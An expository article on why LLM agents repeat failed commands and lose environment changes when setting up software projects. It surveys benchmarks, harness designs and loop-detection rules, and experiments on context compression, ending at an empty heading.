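# Repeated failed commands and lost changes when LLM agents set up software environments

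## What does an LLM agent do when it sets up a software environment?

Setting up a software environment means preparing a computer to build and run a particular software project. Someone who copies a project's source code from a site such as GitHub must still install its programming language, the libraries it calls and perhaps a database, all in versions that work with the code and with each other. Programmers have long done this by hand, but they increasingly give the job to an agent, a large language model (LLM) that issues commands to a computer and reads each result before choosing the next command.

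Two failures recur when agents do this work. An agent repeats a command that cannot succeed on that machine, or it makes a change, such as switching to another language version, that is lost by the time the next command or the next user needs it.

### The parts of a setup

Setup steps vary a lot between programming languages, and even between projects that use the same tools, as Eliseeva, Kovrigin and colleagues note in *EnvBench* (2025), a collection of 994 projects for testing setup methods. But some kinds of step recur across projects.

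Most projects need system packages, which are programs and libraries installed for the whole operating system, such as a compiler or the download tool `curl`. A package manager, such as `apt` on Ubuntu Linux, downloads and installs them and any other packages they require. Programming languages have their own package managers, such as `pip` for Python and `npm` for JavaScript, which install a project's dependencies, the outside libraries that its code calls.

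A version manager keeps several versions of the same software side by side and switches between them, since one project may need Python 3.8 and the next Python 3.12. `pyenv` does this for Python, `sdkman` for Java, and `nvm` for Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser.

An agent may also have to set environment variables, which are named settings that programs read when they start. The most important one here is `PATH`, the list of directories that the system searches when someone types a program's name. If a program's directory is not on that list, typing its name produces a "command not found" error, even though the program is on the disk. Some projects also need services, which are programs that keep running in the background, such as a web server. *SetupBench* (Arora, Jang and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) tests agents on all of this with 93 tasks, in which an agent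 starts from a bare Linux system and has to install packages, resolve conflicts between them, initialise databases and configure services.

### Why people automate it

The older reason is that setup takes up developers' time. Eliseeva and colleagues cite a 2020 survey by Aghajani and colleagues in which 68% of developers called incomplete documentation of installation, deployment and release a significant issue. They also cite a 2023 study by Storks and colleagues, which found that people trying to reproduce language-processing research considered setup the hardest part and that it could take several hours.

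The newer reason comes from AI development. A coding model that fixes a bug has to run the project's tests to find out whether the fix worked, and so does anyone grading it. *EnvPilot* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains that in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, the reward for a coding task comes from running code, so in a broken environment the model learns from setup errors instead of from its own code. This kind of training uses thousands of projects. *DockSmith* (2026) describes over 30,000 verified environments from more than 15,000 GitHub projects, and attributes the small share of projects usable for training to brittle automated setup.

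Setting up software environments remains hard for agents. *EnvAgent* (2026) reports a test on 54 open-source projects and research artifacts. The general coding agents Codex and Claude Code produced 23.5 working environments on average, compared with 43.5 for a multi-agent system designed for the task.

### Shells, exit codes and containers

An agent sets up an environment by reading and writing text. *Terminal Agents*, a survey by Bin, Yuan and colleagues (2026), distinguishes layers that people often treat as one in everyday speech. The terminal is the channel that carries text in and out. The shell is the program that interprets the text as commands, and the most familiar shell on Linux is Bash. A command can be the name of a program followed by its options, as in `pip install numpy`, or an instruction to the shell itself, such as `cd`, which changes the current directory.

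A command can return text on two channels, standard output for ordinary results and standard error for error messages and warnings. When it ends, it also returns a number called the exit code. According to GNU's *Exit Status*, a page of the Bash manual, zero means success and any other number means failure. Different nonzero codes can indicate different kinds of failure. For example, 127 means that the shell did not find the command.

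A package manager can return an exit code of zero even when it has installed the wrong package for a project. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) follows an agent as it sets up DataHub, a project that combines Java, Python and JavaScript parts. At step 7, the agent installed version 17 of Node.js without any error. That version comes with a security library that has dropped an older hashing method, which the project's web interface needed to build. The failure appeared only at step 14.

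Linux also restricts what each user can do. The root user can change anything on the system, but an ordinary user cannot install system packages. Putting `sudo` in front of a command runs it with root's permissions, if `sudo` is installed and the user is allowed to use it. Many machines that agents work on do not have `sudo` because the agent is already root.

Those machines are mostly containers. A container is an isolated Linux system that runs on a larger computer and starts from a stored template called an image. Docker is the usual software for making both, and a Dockerfile lists the steps for building an image. According to course notes from the University of Illinois, a change made while building an image appears in every container started from it, but a command run later inside one container affects only that container. A careless agent therefore cannot easily damage the host computer,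 but its work is lost when the container is deleted unless somebody saves the container's state or writes the steps down.

### The Bash Agent of EnvBench

The harness is the program between the model and the container. It runs the model's commands, returns the results and manages the history of the run. The model itself retains nothing between steps, so the harness resends the history with each request. What the harness returns after a command is called an observation. The full record of a run, including the model's reasoning, its commands and the observations, is called a trajectory.

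Eliseeva and colleagues built the Bash Agent, one of the simplest harnesses of this kind, and published it with EnvBench in March 2025. They ran it on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which are far behind the models of late 2026, but the cycle is still the common pattern. *Speculative Forking* (2026) describes the same cycle in current setup agents, which run an action, observe the feedback, and decide on the next step.

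The Bash Agent has a single tool, which accepts a shell command. A run goes like this:

1. The model receives the task, thinks in writing about what to do, and names a command.
2. The harness runs the command inside a container, with a limit of 360 seconds.
3. The harness returns the text from standard output and standard error. If the text exceeds 5,000 characters, the model gets the beginning and the end, and the harness drops the middle.
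4. The model reads this and names another command, for at most 30 rounds. If it replies without using the tool, the run ends there.

These limits affect what the agent can find out. Installation logs run to thousands of lines, and a full log would crowd out everything else the model has to read. Keeping both ends of the log is reasonable because errors often come last, but it cuts any error in the middle of a long log. *SETA* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a tighter version of the same rule in a harness for training agents, keeping 500 characters from each end. The harness also saves the full text to a file inside the container, where the agent can look up the missing part. When a command exceeds its time limit, the harness keeps it running as a background session that the agent can check later.

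Every command counts toward the limit of 30 rounds, so an agent that uses six rounds on an installation that cannot work has lost a fifth of its run.

EnvBench's containers for Python projects come with `pyenv` and Python versions 3.8 to 3.13 already installed, and those for Java and Kotlin projects come with `sdkman` and Java 11. For many Python projects, the agent can therefore get the right language version by switching to one that is already installed.

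The Bash Agent's installation of the Python library `tablib` is a small example of this cycle working. The library's README, where a developer would look first, has no installation instructions. The agent, running on GPT-4o-mini, opened the project's configuration file, read that the library needs Python 3.9 or later, and installed it with all its optional dependencies. When the same model got a single request and couldn't run anything, it wrote a script that left out the optional dependencies. A third method explored the files but wrote its script in one go, and it chose Python 3.8, which is too old.

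The Bash Agent's final output is also a script. The harness builds it from every command that ended with exit code zero, in order, and discards the rest. Eliseeva and colleagues then run the script in a separate container holding a copy of the project and check the result there, rather than in the container where the agent worked. With GPT-4o, the scripts average about 10 lines for Python projects and 13 for Java and Kotlin. The whole procedure cost 15 to 20 cents per project at February 2025 prices.

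Feedback is the main advantage of this design. When a model writes a script without feedback, the most common reason it fails is that it calls a tool the system doesn't have. The Bash Agent sees the error at once and can install the tool or choose another. Even so, Eliseeva and colleagues read a small sample of scripts and found that the agent sometimes "continues trying to attempt the same failing action repeatedly", though they don't report how often.

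### Two failures

Shen and colleagues give a clear example of such repetition. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, install and configure the web server nginx in a container without `sudo`. Its first command, `sudo apt install nginx`, failed with "sudo: command not found". Without written reasoning, the model next tried to install `sudo` with `sudo apt install -y sudo`, and got the same error. With written reasoning switched on, the same model identified the circularity and left out the first `sudo`. A version that Shen and colleagues had trained further on terminal tasks also left it out, and installed nginx in the same command.

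The two failing commands are worded differently but fail for the same reason, so the second is a near-repeat. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) would not count this as a loop, because it counts only identical calls that return identical results. Later in the same run, the untrained model did repeat a command exactly. It tried to start nginx with `systemctl`, which depends on a background manager that the container was not running. It then installed more than 200 megabytes of software to supply that manager, ran the same command again, and got the same error. This repeat is easier to excuse because the model had installed the software in between, although doing so did not fix the error.

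The other failure looks different at first. Chen, Lin and colleagues inspected the failed runs of their own agent, which used the model DeepSeek-V3-0324. In one run, on the web framework Nuxt, the agent installed the package manager `pnpm` successfully but did not run the `source` command that would have loaded the new `PATH` into its shell, so later commands could not find `pnpm`. The program was on the disk, but the shell lacked the `PATH` setting needed to find it. Such settings belong to one running shell and are lost when it ends.

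Sometimes lost changes become apparent only after the agent has finished. Arora and colleagues list "non-persistent environment modifications" among the systematic failures of OpenHands, a widely used open-source coding agent, and add that these disrupt collaboration between agents and people. A developer who opens a new terminal after the agent has reported success may be unable to use the tools it installed. Li and colleagues similarly warn that temporarily set variables or a directory changed by hand can make a setup look complete in the session where the agent made it.

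In the `sudo` case, the agent failed to learn from a result. The machine had returned everything the agent needed, but the agent did not use it in the next command. In the `pnpm` case, the agent could have read every result correctly and still gone wrong, because the installation succeeded but the machine did not keep the setting that made `pnpm` usable. The first error appeared only when a later command needed `pnpm`, so reading error messages better would have helped the agent recover sooner but not avoid the problem.

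Losing a change can also make an agent repeat work. In *Cursor not using bun*, a thread on the support forum of the code editor Cursor, a user reports that the editor's agent cannot run `bun`, a JavaScript tool installed on the machine. According to a reply, the `bun` installer writes its `PATH` setting to a startup file that the agent's shell does not read, so the agent sets the variable again before each command. Another thread, *Agent Shell tool runs with empty PATH*, describes a shell that starts with an empty or stripped `PATH`, so even basic Unix tools fail. The user writes that agents often try the same logic several ways, using longer shell scripts or Python, before something works, and that users pay for the failed attempts. Two forum threads cannot show how common this is.

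It also makes trajectories harder to interpret, because an agent that sets the same variable twenty times can seem to be learning nothing even when each repetition has an effect. In the `bun` case, each repetition worked for exactly one command. If the agent had only stopped repeating the setting, it could not have used `bun` at all. The fix was to put the setting in a file that the agent's shell reads.

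## When is a repeated command a loop, and how is one detected?

A person reading a trajectory can usually tell when the agent is stuck, but a program that counts or interrupts loops needs a fixed rule to distinguish a useless repetition from a sensible second attempt. The nginx task that Shen and colleagues describe contains both within a dozen steps.

### The nginx task, turn by turn

Shen and colleagues asked three variants of Qwen3-8B to set up a web server inside a Docker container. Each had to install the server, define a log format, limit the rate of requests, add a 404 page and start the server on port 8080. The variants were the plain model, the same model with written reasoning switched on, and a version the researchers had trained further. All three began with `sudo apt install nginx`, which failed because `sudo` was missing, but their next commands differed.

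| Variant | Second command | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | `sudo apt install -y sudo` | The same error |
| With written reasoning | `apt update && apt install -y sudo` | Installs `sudo` but not nginx, which came two turns later |
| Trained further | `apt update && apt install -y sudo nginx` | Installs both |

Both variants of the command without the `sudo` prefix installed the program, which means that the agent was already root and did not need `sudo`.

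Later, the trained variant had to get its configuration file to pass nginx's checks. At turn 8, it got an error because the log format was at the top level of the file, so it moved the setting into the right block. At turn 10, it got an error about a missing section and added the section. The syntax check then passed. An agent doing this kind of work may run the same check after every edit, and the repetition is useful because each run returns a different error.

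The last difficulty was starting the server. The plain model ran `systemctl start nginx` at turn 7, installed systemd, the service manager that the command depends on, and ran the command again at turn 9. It got the same error, and the run stalled. The trained variant found no `systemctl` in its container, reasoned that a Docker container has no systemd, and started the server by running `nginx` directly. It passed all eight of the task's tests, while the other two variants passed one each.

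Shen and colleagues picked this single task to illustrate the effect of their training, so it doesn't show how often such things happen. But it does show why detection is difficult. The plain model's second command was hopeless even though its text was new, while its command at turn 9 was easier to justify even though it was an exact copy.

### An exact definition

In *DeLoop*, published in October 2026, Chen and colleagues give a definition that a program can apply without any judgement. Every step of a run gets a signature, which consists of the agent's call and the observation that came back:

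x_t = (κ(a_t), o_t)

Here a_t is the call at step t, which in a terminal is a command, and o_t is the observation. The function κ puts the call in a standard form so that formatting differences don't count. Step t is a repeat if x_t = x_i for some earlier step i. A run loops if it has at least one repeat, and the loop rate is the percentage of runs that loop.

Chen and colleagues apply this mainly to CodeGym, a benchmark by Du and colleagues (2025) in which an agent solves tasks through a sequence of calls to small tools. In one task, the agent counts clusters of online servers on a grid. One tool finds the next unvisited server, and another marks a server as visited. A Qwen3-8B agent ran the same search three times without marking the server it had found, so it got the same coordinates each time and only the first search was useful.

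The definition compares each step with every earlier step, so a repeat need not come directly after the original. The `systemctl` command at turn 9 counts as a repeat of the one at turn 7, although an installation came between them. One repeat is enough, so an agent that lists the same directory twice in a run of fifty steps has looped by this measure, even if it finished the task without trouble. A loop rate of 50% therefore means that half the runs contain at least one repeat, not that half got stuck.

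Of the repeated calls that the untrained Qwen3-8B made on CodeGym, 29.9% returned something new. A rule that compared only the calls, and not the observations they returned, would have counted all of these as loops.

"Nothing new" also means nothing new relative to the full record of the run, which may be longer than what the model can still read. Many harnesses use context compression, shortening or summarising the history to fit the model's input limit. If a summary has dropped a file's contents, reading the file again lets the model see them again, but the definition still counts this as a repeat because the same output appears earlier in the record. This matters for the DeLoop figures because Chen and colleagues take most of them from runs with compressed histories.

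In environment setup, the exact-match definition can also flag commands that the agent needs to repeat, a problem that CodeGym's search tool does not have. Many shell commands, such as `cd`, `export` and `source`, print nothing when they succeed, and an agent whose shell loses its settings between commands has to keep rerunning them. In the `bun` case, the Cursor agent set `PATH` anew before each command. If it had used a separate `export` line, the text and the empty output would have been the same every time. The definition would have flagged every `export` after the first, although the later commands would have failed without them.

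### Near-repeats, alternating fixes and legitimate retries

An exact-match rule cannot catch near-repeats such as the plain model's attempt to install `sudo` with `sudo`. Installing nginx and installing `sudo` are different requests, so the commands still differ after κ normalizes spaces and the order of options.

Agents can also go round among several different fixes, none of which works. Bin and colleagues describe such a run on a SetupBench task with the label prometheus-bd5b2ea. They used a simple harness, mini-SWE-agent, with the 2026 model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The agent had to get a project in the Go language to build. It moved back and forth among:

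- installing Go
- running `go build`
- running `go mod download`, which fetches the project's dependencies
- changing the proxy settings and the checksum settings
- wrapping commands in a time limit
- clearing locks on the download cache

Many attempts ended in a timeout or a failed download. Of the commands that managed the environment, 41.9% returned a nonzero exit code, and the task failed.

Most of these steps are defensible individually. An experienced developer might also change the proxy setting and retry after a failed download. The problem becomes visible only over a longer series of steps, when repeated changes leave the build no nearer to working. Bin and colleagues conclude that an agent in this position needs a stable strategy and evidence that its changes alter the state of the build. A detector would need the same evidence, so it would have to compare the error before and after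 each fix, which is harder than comparing commands.

A second run from the same survey is even harder to classify. The task magsac-install, from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1, requires the agent to compile the image-processing library OpenCV from source and then install a Python module, `pymagsac`. With the same model and harness, the agent installed dependencies repeatedly, updated parts of the source tree, started several OpenCV builds, some in the background, and tried imports. When it stopped, the grader's test still failed with "No module named 'pymagsac'".

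Repeated builds are normal when compiling a large library, since each failed build tends to reveal the next missing piece. The agent in the magsac run also got past some of its problems. Bin and colleagues used a language model to judge its recovery attempts, and 41.4% succeeded, compared with 18.8% in the prometheus run. They also found no check in the last part of the trajectory that would have revealed the missing module. So the magsac run includes a lot of repetition, but it looks closer to the other failure, in which the agent leaves an environment without something it needs.

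A detector cannot simply forbid repetition, because some retries are legitimate. A repeated command can succeed if something relevant has changed since the last attempt. The agent may have made the change itself, most commonly by editing a file before running the tests again. Something may also have changed without the agent's involvement, such as the clearing of a network fault that made a download fail. Bin and colleagues instruct their judging model not to treat every repetition as a mistake, since the agent may be checking its work or trying again after something has changed.

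### Detectors that watch a run

The exact-match definition suits counting repeats after a run, when a wrong flag adds only a little error to a statistic. During a run, a harness that acts on a wrong flag may block a command that was about to work, so detectors used this way usually wait for more than one repeat.

OpenHands, the open-source coding agent, has one of the strictest rules for detecting loops. According to Chen and colleagues, it considers an agent stuck after four consecutive steps with identical actions and identical observations. Any difference in command or output resets the count. False alarms should be rare, since few sensible plans involve four identical attempts with four identical results. But the rule misses many loops. For example, an agent that alternates between two useless commands never produces two identical steps in a row. Even when the rule does detect a loop,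 the agent has already used four steps.

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes a rule that counts repeated calls even when they are not consecutive. Bui added it to OpenDev, an open-source command-line coding agent, after watching agents repeatedly call the same tool with the same arguments, for instance to read a file that did not exist. OpenDev already limited the number of steps and counted consecutive file reads, but these checks reacted late and also reacted to different calls of the same type.

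The rule works as follows:

1. The model proposes a tool call, such as a shell command.
2. Before running it, the harness computes a fingerprint from the tool's name and its arguments. It uses MD5, a standard function that turns any text into a short code. Identical calls always get the same code, and the smallest difference in the text gives another one.
3. The harness adds the fingerprint to a list of the 20 most recent ones.
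4. If any fingerprint occurs three times or more in that list, the harness does not run the call. It puts a warning in front of the model instead, and if the same call comes back after that, it pauses and asks the user whether to go on.

Bui's pseudocode differs slightly from this description. It pauses at once, without the warning, and it tests the highest count in the whole list rather than the count of the new call. Read literally, it would pause even on a different command issued right after the third repeat, because the three old fingerprints are still in the list.

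Because the fingerprint leaves out the output, the harness can stop the third attempt before it runs, which a rule that needs that attempt's output cannot do. But the harness also cannot detect whether the earlier attempts returned different results. An agent that edits a configuration file and runs `nginx -t` after each edit would trigger the warning on its third check if all of this happened within 20 calls. The harness also misses near-repeats, since adding `-y` to a command changes the fingerprint completely.

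The detector in *CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) uses a rule that takes little compute to find suspicious moments, and asks the model only about those. Lee and Choi argue that a small model often cannot judge whether it is making progress, and that a rule on its own may flag legitimate repetition. Their agents work on a graphical desktop, where they look at screenshots and click, scroll or type, but the detector's design would also work in a terminal.

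The rule compares each proposed action with the last five. It fires in any of these situations:

- The agent is about to act on roughly the same spot of the screen, in the same way, for the third time.
- It is about to scroll or wait for the third time.
- It is about to type exactly the same text or press the same keys for the third time.
- Its last two written responses were identical, and it is about to take the same type of action again.
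- Its recent actions form a repeating cycle of two to four steps. For this test the harness looks back over eight actions.

When the rule fires, the harness prompts the same model to judge whether carrying out the action would continue a loop. The model's input includes the task, the current screenshot, the recent steps and the proposed action, but not which rule fired, to avoid biasing the answer. The harness looks for another action only if the model answers that the action would continue a loop or that the agent should switch strategy.

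The OpenHands rule, as described above, and the OpenDev rule both lack the test for cycles. This test would catch, after the second round, an agent that alternates between two failing commands. It would probably not catch the prometheus run, where the agent moved among half a dozen kinds of fix in no regular order. Lee and Choi acknowledge that their detector may miss longer or irregular cycles. It requires an exact match for typed text, so it would also miss the near-repeat in the nginx task.

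Lee and Choi tested how sensitive the rule should be, using the small model Qwen3-VL-8B on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks without CANDID, 34.8% with the usual threshold of three repeats, and only 33.0% with a threshold of two. Raising the threshold from three to four or five changed little. They suggest that a threshold of two interrupts actions the agent had good reason to repeat.

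The differences are small, and results varied by about one percentage point between trials, so this is weak evidence about the right threshold. If the explanation is correct, the model's second opinion also seems unreliable, because the model had to confirm each loop at either threshold, and a reliable check would have filtered out the extra false alarms. Lee and Choi could not test this directly because OSWorld has no labels for the steps at which an agent is really stuck. They could only look at whether the task succeeded in the end.

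The judging model in the survey by Bin and colleagues examines runs after they have ended, so it can also use the steps that followed a suspected error. Rules first select episodes where the agent may have lost track of the machine's state. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then reads from eight steps before the suspicious one to two steps after it, and classifies whether the agent acted on information that was out of date, contradicted or forgotten. A "duplicate loop" is one of the errors it can report. Bin and colleagues discard answers for which the model reports a confidence below 0.7.

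Such a judge reads the commands and error messages together, so it can in principle recognise a near-repeat. It can also avoid flagging a legitimate retry. But with a window of eleven steps, it cannot detect a pattern that spans thirty. The judge here was also the same model that had produced the runs. Bin and colleagues inspected a sample of its answers by hand and treat the resulting figures as auxiliary. They describe the confidence threshold as a practical filter, not a calibrated probability.

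### Finding possible loops in the agent's code

All of these detectors need a run to analyze. IAL-Scan, presented in *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), looks for problems before a run, in the source code of the program around the model. It searches for "infinite agentic loops", which are places where the program can keep calling a model or a tool with no effective limit.

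One example comes from the open-source project bisheng. Part of its code repeatedly sends the conversation to a language model for as long as the model's reply ends in a request for a tool. Each pass with a web search lengthens the conversation by adding the reply and the tool's result. The loop ends if the model stops requesting tools, but nothing guarantees that it will, and the code sets no maximum number of passes and no time limit.

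IAL-Scan finds such places by first translating a project's Python files into a common list of facts, such as loops, model calls, tool calls, changes to stored data, limits and exits. This translation is necessary because agent frameworks, the libraries on which developers build agents, express the same loop in very different ways, often without any visible loop in the code. IAL-Scan, which covers eight frameworks, then connects the facts in a graph of how execution can move from one to the next, and searches the graph for cycles that contain costly calls or growing data.

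For each cycle, it checks whether a limit covers the repeated part. A cap on one agent's turns does not count if an outer loop can restart that agent indefinitely, and neither does an exit that depends on the model's reply. Finally, a language model, GPT-5.5, reviews the relevant code and discards harmless candidates.

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 agent projects. Its graph search found 340 candidates, and the language model filter reduced these to 74. Two of the researchers reviewed the 74 by hand and confirmed 68, spread over 47 projects. The other six were false alarms, compared with 272 if the filter had not been used. "Confirmed" means the reviewers agreed that the code permits an unbounded loop, not that they saw one run.

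This check is useful to anyone who writes a harness, but it helps little with the `sudo` case, because Hou and colleagues deliberately exclude lack of progress that can't be inferred from the code. EnvBench's Bash Agent, for example, stops after 30 rounds. That limit covers the whole run, so an agent could spend all 30 rounds on `sudo` in a container that lacks it, and the harness's loop would still be properly bounded.

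### Three rules on the same trace

The five commands below show how the rules differ. The first two are the plain model's commands from the nginx task. The other three are invented to include an exact repeat and a network fault.

| Step | Command | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `sudo apt install nginx` | sudo: command not found |
| 2 | `sudo apt install -y sudo` | sudo: command not found |
| 3 | `sudo apt install nginx` | sudo: command not found |
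| 4 | `apt install -y nginx` | Temporary failure resolving the package server's address |
| 5 | `apt install -y nginx` | The same temporary failure |

A good detector would flag steps 2 and 3, since nothing has changed and `sudo` is still missing. It would not flag step 5, because the agent has dropped `sudo`, the new command is correct, and a network fault may clear up by itself.

There are three simple rules for detecting loops. The exact-match rule is the DeLoop definition. The consecutive rule flags a step if its command and output are both identical to those of the step directly before it. The cause rule uses the error message to determine why a command failed, and flags the step if an earlier one failed for the same reason.

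| Step | Correct answer | Exact match | Consecutive repeat | Same cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Flag | Missed | Missed | Flagged |
| 3 | Flag | Flagged | Missed | Flagged |
| 5 | Do not flag | Wrongly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Wrongly flagged |

The consecutive rule does worst, because it misses both useless commands and flags only the reasonable one. With the OpenHands threshold of four in a row, it would flag nothing here, which avoids the mistake at step 5 but would let the agent continue the pattern of steps 1 to 3 indefinitely. OpenDev's fingerprint rule would not flag anything in these five steps either, because no command occurs three times. But if the network recovered and the agent tried `apt install -y nginx` again at step 6, that would be the third identical call, and the harness would block the only attempt that would have succeeded.

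If each line of output starts with the time of day, the outputs of steps 1 and 3 no longer match, and neither do those of steps 4 and 5, so the exact-match rule and the consecutive rule flag nothing. OpenDev's rule is unaffected because it ignores the output. The cause rule is also unaffected if it looks only for the error message.

Real output often contains changing text of this sort. Download tools print times and speeds, and test runners print how long the tests took. A harness can also introduce it. The one Shen and colleagues use saves long outputs to a file with a timestamp in its name, so two identical installation logs will look different if the observation mentions that file.

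One remedy is to remove times and similar details before comparing. The DeLoop formula does this for the call but not for the observation. Doing it for observations too would restore the flag at step 3, but it could erase a difference that matters. If an agent checks a server's log twice and finds the same line with a later time, that time may be the only evidence that the server is still running.

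A harness can also create the opposite error. If it cuts the middle out of long outputs, two builds that failed at different points may leave the same beginning and end. The exact-match rule would then flag the second build as a repeat, although the agent had made progress.

The cause rule did best in the example. One could correct its mistake at step 5 by adding a list of temporary causes, such as network faults and locked files, for which the agent may retry a few times. None of the detectors above includes exactly this kind of rule, perhaps because working out the cause is the difficult part. If the rule matches only the words "command not found", it will treat a missing `sudo` and a missing `curl` as the same problem, and flag an agent that has just run into a new problem. If it compares the whole message, it will miss a repeated problem when a different shell's error message has different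 wording.

Sometimes the same error message has different causes. With `pnpm`, for example, an agent may get "command not found" before installation because the program is missing, and again afterward because the program's directory is not in `PATH`. The agent has solved the first problem by then, even though the message is the same.

The cause rule could therefore restart its count whenever the agent has successfully changed something since the last failure. This would not affect the five-step trace, because the attempt to install `sudo` at step 2 failed and left the machine unchanged. In the `systemctl` episode, the agent did install systemd, so it would get one more try at turn 9 without a flag, which seems fair. The modified rule would also handle the `pnpm` case correctly. But in the prometheus run, the agent kept changing settings between failed builds, and if each change raised no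 error, the rule would never flag it.

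## Why does a model repeat a command that has just failed?

A harness can detect a repeated command without identifying why the model issued it. Correcting the behaviour is harder because the possible causes need different remedies. A better record of earlier commands would help an agent that has lost track of its first attempt, but not one that misinterprets an error message still in its context.

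A model may repeat a failed command for any of five main reasons, and more than one may apply to the same run. The record of the first attempt may no longer be in the model's input. The model may have the record but fail to use it. A failed command leaves the machine as it was, so the model faces the same situation again. The model may misread the error. Or it may be reproducing a pattern from the installation guides in its training text.

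### When the record is gone

Chen and colleagues tested what happens when the model's input leaves out an earlier command. They rebuilt 300 histories from 253 CodeGym tasks, each history ending just before Qwen3-8B had to choose its next action. They made two versions of each history, one that kept the most recent completed call and its result and one that left them out. The model repeated the call in 3.3% of samples when the call and result were included and in 48.8% when they were left out.

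This is strong evidence, because the researchers fixed the 300 points before sampling and changed only the record. The sample includes both runs that later looped and runs that did not, and the gap is still 44.3 percentage points when the two groups are weighted by their real proportions. The wording of the record hardly matters. At 150 other points, where the model had looped, it repeated the call in 15.3% of samples with the original record, 17.6% with a one-line statement of the call and its result, and 43.3% with neither.

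In ordinary use, context compression removes records from the history. The DeLoop harness compresses the history when it exceeds 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words). It keeps the instructions, the task and the six latest messages, and replaces everything in between with a summary that the same model writes. Compression at 4,096 tokens raised Qwen3-8B's loop rate from 29.0% to 57.3%, and compression at 2,048 tokens raised it to 64.7%.

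Such limits are tiny by current standards, so an agent with a larger input limit would compress its history much later. But larger models can show the effect too. On the 139 tasks where compression took place, Gemini 3.1 Pro looped in 33.1% of runs with the full history and 61.9% with summaries. Llama-3.1-8B looped in about 44% of runs either way, so the effect doesn't occur in every model.

Compression can also give an agent a sensible reason to repeat work. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the model MiniMax-M3 on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps where an agent can look up again anything it has forgotten. At each of 590 points where compression had occurred, they restored the apps to the same state and let the agent continue for up to five actions with either the raw recent history or the summary.

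With the summary, the first action was blocked or failed about 11 more times per hundred continuations. It repeated an earlier call only about three more times per hundred, but the increase in repeats was larger from the second action on. This order suggests that the agent first tried something the app refused, then repeated earlier calls to check the current state. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) reports a similar pattern for GPT-5.6 Luna and MiniMax-M3, whose extra steps after compression look like attempts to rebuild lost information. It also finds that most compressions are mildly harmful and a few are severely so.

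Lost facts seem to be only part of the problem. On AppWorld, dropping the oldest messages worked as well as or slightly better than summarising them, except under the tightest limit. Min and colleagues suggest that an agent can tell how far it has got from the latest steps when they are kept word for word, and that a summary makes this less clear.

### When the model can still see its first attempt

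Missing records cannot explain the second `sudo` command in the nginx task, because the error was only one step back.

Loops are common even when the model's input contains the full history. Qwen3-8B's loop rate in such runs was 29.0%. For the compressed runs, Chen and colleagues checked whether each repeated call was still in the model's input. In 25.2% of these runs, the agent repeated a call that it could still read word for word. In another 32.1%, it repeated only calls that the harness had already summarised. Compression therefore seems to make loops more common, though they also occur without it.

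Adding a list of past actions to the summary barely helped. Qwen3-8B looped in 57.3% of runs with the ordinary summary, 52.0% when the summary included a trace of every executed call, and 62.7% when it included a ledger of actions already tried. The trace and the ledger each had only one evaluation run of 300 tasks, so small differences between them mean little, but neither reduced looping nearly as much as keeping the full history did.

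This seems at odds with the 3.3% figure, which suggests that a model with a record rarely repeats itself. The number of steps in a run may partly explain the difference. Full-history runs averaged about 12 steps, and a 3.3% chance of a repeat at each step would produce at least one repeat in about a third of runs. This estimate is rough because the experiment measured repeats of the latest call and the chance probably varies between steps.

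The record of an earlier call also becomes less effective at preventing a repeat as the run goes on. At points where Qwen3-8B had looped, it repeated the call in 4.9% of samples if the history ended right after the call's first run, and in 16.5% with the full history up to the loop. With a written plan instead, in the form of a note that the action had been proposed but not run, the model issued the action in 73.9% of samples, practically the same as without the note.

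The model did use the record to some extent to tell loops from legitimate retries. At 80 points where retrying was reasonable because an earlier call had returned something different, it repeated the call in 51.7% of samples.

### Copying earlier mistakes

Seeing earlier failed commands can also make a model more likely to repeat them. Language models learn by predicting how a text continues, and the most likely continuation of a transcript full of failed attempts may be another failed attempt.

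*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tests whether errors in a model's history make later errors more likely. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a number to each word. At every turn it receives a word and adds that word's number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a mix of right and wrong ones and measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was. Large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 performed well after a long error-free history, but their accuracy also fell as the share of errors rose.

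Qwen3 models with written reasoning switched on did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that either reinforcement learning made these models less inclined to continue a pattern, or removing earlier reasoning from the history weakened the history's influence. Both explanations fit the nginx task, where the same Qwen3-8B dropped the useless prefix once it reasoned in writing, but that is a single example.

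Earlier errors may also mislead reasoning models on harder problems. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models failed attempts at eight kinds of reasoning task. Performance dropped by 10% to 20%, and the new answers contained errors structurally similar to the old ones. Telling the model that the earlier attempt was wrong did not remove the effect, and a terminal error message gives an agent much the same information. *Pigeonholing* (2026) adds that earlier errors can mislead models even on problems they would otherwise answer confidently.

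Similar copying occurs in agents. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that a model writing a response gives extra weight to the matching position in its own earlier responses, as if filling in a template. Qwen3-8B's average score across eight simulated environments, including mazes and web shopping, rose from 54.4 with its complete history to 68.9 when the harness cut the history back to the latest round each time it reached 12 rounds.

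Clearing history had the opposite effect on CodeGym. When Chen and colleagues had the harness cut the history from 12 rounds to six, the loop rate rose from 29.0% to 37.0% and task success fell slightly. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Wan and colleagues measured scores rather than exact repeats, and their tasks may depend less on remembering particular calls.

A record of earlier commands may also make a model less likely to repeat one exactly but more likely to issue similar ones. On CodeGym, compressing the history raised exact repeats from 6.6% to 24.8% of Qwen3-8B's actions, but near-duplicate calls fell from 46.7% to 34.3%. Such an effect would fit the `sudo` case, where the second command kept the form of the first. However, many near-duplicates on CodeGym are ordinary searching, and with the full history they were more common in runs that solved the task.

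### When nothing has changed

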